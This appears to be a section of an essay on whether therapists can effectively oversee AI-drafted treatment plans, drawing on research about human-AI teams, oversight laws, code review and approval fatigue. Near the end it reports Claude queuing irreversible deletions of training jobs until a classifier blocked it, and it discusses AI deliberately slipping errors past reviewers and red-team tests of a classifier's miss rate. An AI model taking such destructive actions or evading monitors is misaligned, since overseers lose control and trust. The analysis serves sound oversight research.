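Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can reduce the risks of an AI system only if she can change what happens, knows enough about the situation, controls her own attention and actions, and wants to prevent harm. In a clinic, she therefore needs the authority to refuse a draft, information beyond what the AI supplied, the competence to use that information, and enough time. She also needs feedback on results to learn when to trust the AI.

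| Condition | In the therapist's favor | Against her |
|---|---|---|
| Information the AI did not supply | She was in the session and can call the patient | Her memory fades, and the clinic may delete the transcript |
| Competence | She is trained to diagnose and plan | Clinicians often disagree, and experience adds little accuracy |
| Time | She can concentrate on first plans and major revisions | The clinic may fill the hours saved with appointments |
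| Authority to refuse | She can rewrite or reject any draft | Rejecting a draft means writing one herself |
| Feedback on results | Patients come back, often weekly | Results are slow and ambiguous, and patients may hide them |

The therapist's clearest advantage is information. Someone who has only the draft can check whether its parts agree, but not whether they are true.

A therapist who may reject any AI-drafted treatment plan but has no time to write a replacement has less authority than she appears to have. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system, and her right to refuse is close to being one.

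### Do people and AI do better together?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. With a difference that large, a randomly chosen result from a person with AI would beat one from a person alone about 67% of the time. But people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

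The loss was concentrated in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). In creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended, the combination performed better (+0.19). That gain is based on only 34 of the 370 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

A therapist who receives a finished AI draft of a treatment plan and chooses whether to sign it is doing something closer to a decision task than a creation task, even though the result is a document. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks go better because people supply the insight while AI fills in the routine parts. If so, a therapist might do better to write the formulation herself and let the AI word the goals than to approve an AI draft of both, though nobody has tested this in therapy.

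In October 2026, the same researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They built a system of AI agents that finds and analyzes new experiments, all involving generative AI. It has collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure is less certain. Still, the shortfall seems to persist with newer AI systems.

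Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This fits the idea of dividing a treatment plan between the clinician and the AI, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

The pattern is similar in medicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and found that the combination did not always do better than the AI alone. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%.

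These averages may be too pessimistic, because most experiments gave people no chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants saw the AI's explanations but never learned the right answers, the human–AI combination performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When they got both, it performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero.

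None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so something else may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues also expect feedback to help less when it is noisy or delayed, as it is in therapy. A therapist who reads the AI's reasons every day but rarely learns how its plans turned out is in much the same position as the participants who did worst.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

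In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world and found two flaws in them.

People mostly can't do what human oversight policies ask of them. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When judges in several American jurisdictions overrode their algorithms, they often did so to detain defendants whom the software had recommended for release. Some judges were also harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same risk score.

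The second flaw is that if reviewers can't catch the errors, requiring human review makes a faulty system look safe. It also shifts the blame from the people who chose the system to the frontline worker who used it. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics raised concerns, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

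Requiring therapists to review AI-drafted treatment plans may reassure patients even if no one has tested whether therapists catch the errors. Therapists may also take the blame for software they didn't choose. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against "scapegoating" human reviewers, since failures are often outside their control.

Green argues that before a government agency starts using an algorithm, it should have to justify that use, show evidence that the planned human review works, and get public approval. A clinic could provide similar evidence by testing whether its clinicians catch errors planted in AI-drafted treatment plans. If an algorithm is too unreliable to use without frequent overrides, Green's advice is to improve it or stop using it.

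One reply is that the evidence is more mixed than Green suggests. Sterz and colleagues point to cases in which operators did catch automated errors, and argue that laws should create the conditions for this. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a Michigan case that gives some support to both sides. A state system accused people of unemployment fraud, and 93% of its accusations were wrong when it acted alone, compared with 44% when a person reviewed them. Human review may have prevented many false accusations, though the two sets of cases may have differed, and a 44% error rate is still terrible.

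Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for that person, including explaining a decision, protecting the dignity of those it affects, taking responsibility, slowing the process down, and taking over when the system fails. They also criticize careless oversight rules, and want regulators to decide which role the person should fill and then regulate the person and machine together. In therapy, a clinician can take the blame for a draft without ever reading it, so a clinic that counts on its therapists to catch errors needs more than their signatures.

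Green's remedy also suits a government agency better than a five-therapist practice, which can't run its own experiments. For small clinics, the software company or a regulator would have to produce the evidence.

### Programmers reviewing AI-written code

Software development shows what can happen when AI produces work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that set out in June 2025 to double each engineer's output of pull requests, or proposed code changes. By April 2026 it had nearly done so. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

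| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps much of the old review had caught few problems, or the AI reviewers were good replacements. He and colleagues also point out that their measures miss many defects and maintenance problems, so any damage may not have shown up yet. They found no sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out a slow one.

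Programmers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that more and larger pull requests led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Some companies have given up on human review. StrongDM, for example, instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code.

A clinic could drift in the same direction with less warning. Code often fails visibly, and a company can count the changes it reverses. A clinic has no similar count for treatment plans, and a patient who stops coming may never say why.

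### Users approving what AI agents do

The worst detection rate comes from a study of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The agent can run commands on a user's computer and used to ask permission for many of them by default. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic had already described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

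Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid participants. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the participants, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% caught the command when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

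An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). On these figures, the human check added almost nothing, since people caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

The participants were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also ran the study to support a change to its product, which now uses the classifier by default. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

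In ordinary use, users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most of the commands were probably safe. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have found a mistake. Still, they seem to pay more attention to a plan than to a series of small requests.

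That is mildly encouraging for treatment plans, which are also fairly rare and depend on what someone wants. Routine progress notes are more like permission requests. A therapist who has approved 24 acceptable notes this week may not read the 25th very closely.

### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

As AI improves, a reviewer who used to help can begin to do harm. Her effect depends on how many errors she corrects and how many good answers she spoils:

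change in accuracy = (share the AI gets wrong × share of those she corrects) − (share the AI gets right × share of those she spoils)

Suppose a therapist corrects 60% of wrong diagnoses and spoils 5% of right ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she improves the result by 8 points:

(0.20 × 0.60) − (0.80 × 0.05) = 0.12 − 0.04 = +0.08

If a better AI is right 95% of the time, the same therapist makes it slightly worse:

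(0.05 × 0.60) − (0.95 × 0.05) = 0.030 − 0.0475 ≈ −0.02

The clinician is as skilled as before, but with the better AI she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Because this AI is right 95% of the time, she would improve its results only if she corrected wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which she spoils right ones (95 ÷ 5). She corrects 60% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, a ratio of 12, so her changes reduce accuracy overall.

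Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that, overall, people and AI working together did better than either alone when people were the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. An experiment they describe shows both results. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

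Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some do more harm than others. If missing a wrong diagnosis does twice as much harm as overriding a correct one, the therapist needs a ratio of only 9.5 to be useful, and her ratio of 12 is enough. A clinic should therefore decide which errors matter most before concluding that its therapists' oversight does more harm than good.

A therapist who is less accurate than the AI overall can still know something decisive about one patient. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that calculates a treatment's risk on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. That assumption is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can correct it. Similarly, Ms. R.'s therapist has good grounds to overrule a draft that leaves out something Ms. R. told her. A vague sense that the diagnosis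 is wrong is a reason to ask another question, but weaker grounds for overruling a system that is usually right.

Some parts of a plan, such as Ms. R.'s own goals, can't be scored for accuracy. Someone also has to explain the treatment, notice if she agrees only out of politeness, and answer to a licensing board if the treatment goes badly. Software may come to do some of the explaining well, but a board can't discipline it.

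People are less reliable at catching rare failures because a long run of good drafts gives them little reason to stay alert. Although people are often kept involved to catch such failures, an automated check or a regular test with deliberately planted errors may be more dependable than their vigilance.

### Judging work that has no answer key

A treatment plan can't be checked against a correct answer the way a label on a picture of a bird can. The same is true of much of the work people may want advanced AI to do, such as choosing a research strategy or advising a government on a policy whose effects will take years to appear. Supervising AI on work that people can't easily evaluate themselves is a problem AI safety researchers call scalable oversight.

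Therapy plans show why overseeing AI is difficult. Checking a plan can take as much thought as writing one, and a reviewer who disagrees with the AI can't be sure which of them is wrong. Fluent writing can also mislead reviewers, as it may have misled the therapists who rated AI notes as more faithful than human ones. Companies train models partly on people's ratings, so if raters reward notes that only seem faithful, training may produce more of them.

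Researchers have begun to study whether AI can help experts judge work like this. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews, including AI-written ones, of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the papers' code. One wrote that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the code to find a particular problem, which, if real, would undermine the paper's core data.

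The scientists couldn't always tell whether the AI was right. One thought a criticism seemed correct but hadn't read all the code, and another checked a claim with Claude Code. So AI can point out a problem that an expert would have missed, but the expert may still rely on AI to confirm it. These individual comments don't show how much the AI's help improved the scientists' judgment.

*AutoAnalysis* is an example of work that people can check only in part. Its AI agents screened 15,495 records, while the researchers reviewed samples of 30 papers at each stage. They also had a model from a different company check samples of 30, and it agreed with 90% of the decisions about which papers to consider and 83% of those about which to include. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks were small and that models from different companies may make similar errors.

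AI help seems most useful when it gives the reviewer something she can check, such as the transcript links in the workflow described earlier. If the AI only warned that "the diagnosis may be wrong," Ms. R.'s therapist would have to work through the whole case again.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A treatment plan is easier to correct than many things AI agents do. Ms. R. sees her therapist every week, can object to a goal she doesn't share, and may mention the good patches again. By contrast, Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude, working inside the company, tried to shut down processes on a large scale and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of computer chips. The classifier stopped it, but if it hadn't, nobody could have undone the damage later. Therapy can also have irreversible outcomes, including suicide, so a clinic can't count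 on having time to correct every plan.

The therapist also knows far more about her case than most people who supervise AI know about the work they oversee. She gathered much of the evidence herself, whereas someone supervising an agent may see little beyond the agent's account of its work. If therapists still miss serious omissions, supervisors who depend on the AI for their information will probably find them even harder to catch.

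The largest difference is that no AI system in the clinical experiments was trying to get errors past the reviewer. The advice was mistaken, and researchers often chose the errors. A system that was trying to deceive reviewers could put an error where they seldom look, or support a false conclusion with carefully chosen facts. A therapist who catches 70% of ordinary mistakes might catch far fewer attempts to deceive.

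Developers of AI agents already test their safeguards against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work to see whether Anthropic's classifier would detect them. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made changes. Nobody appears to have tested clinicians this way, for instance by having a model write drafts designed to get a wrong diagnosis past a therapist who has interviewed the patient.
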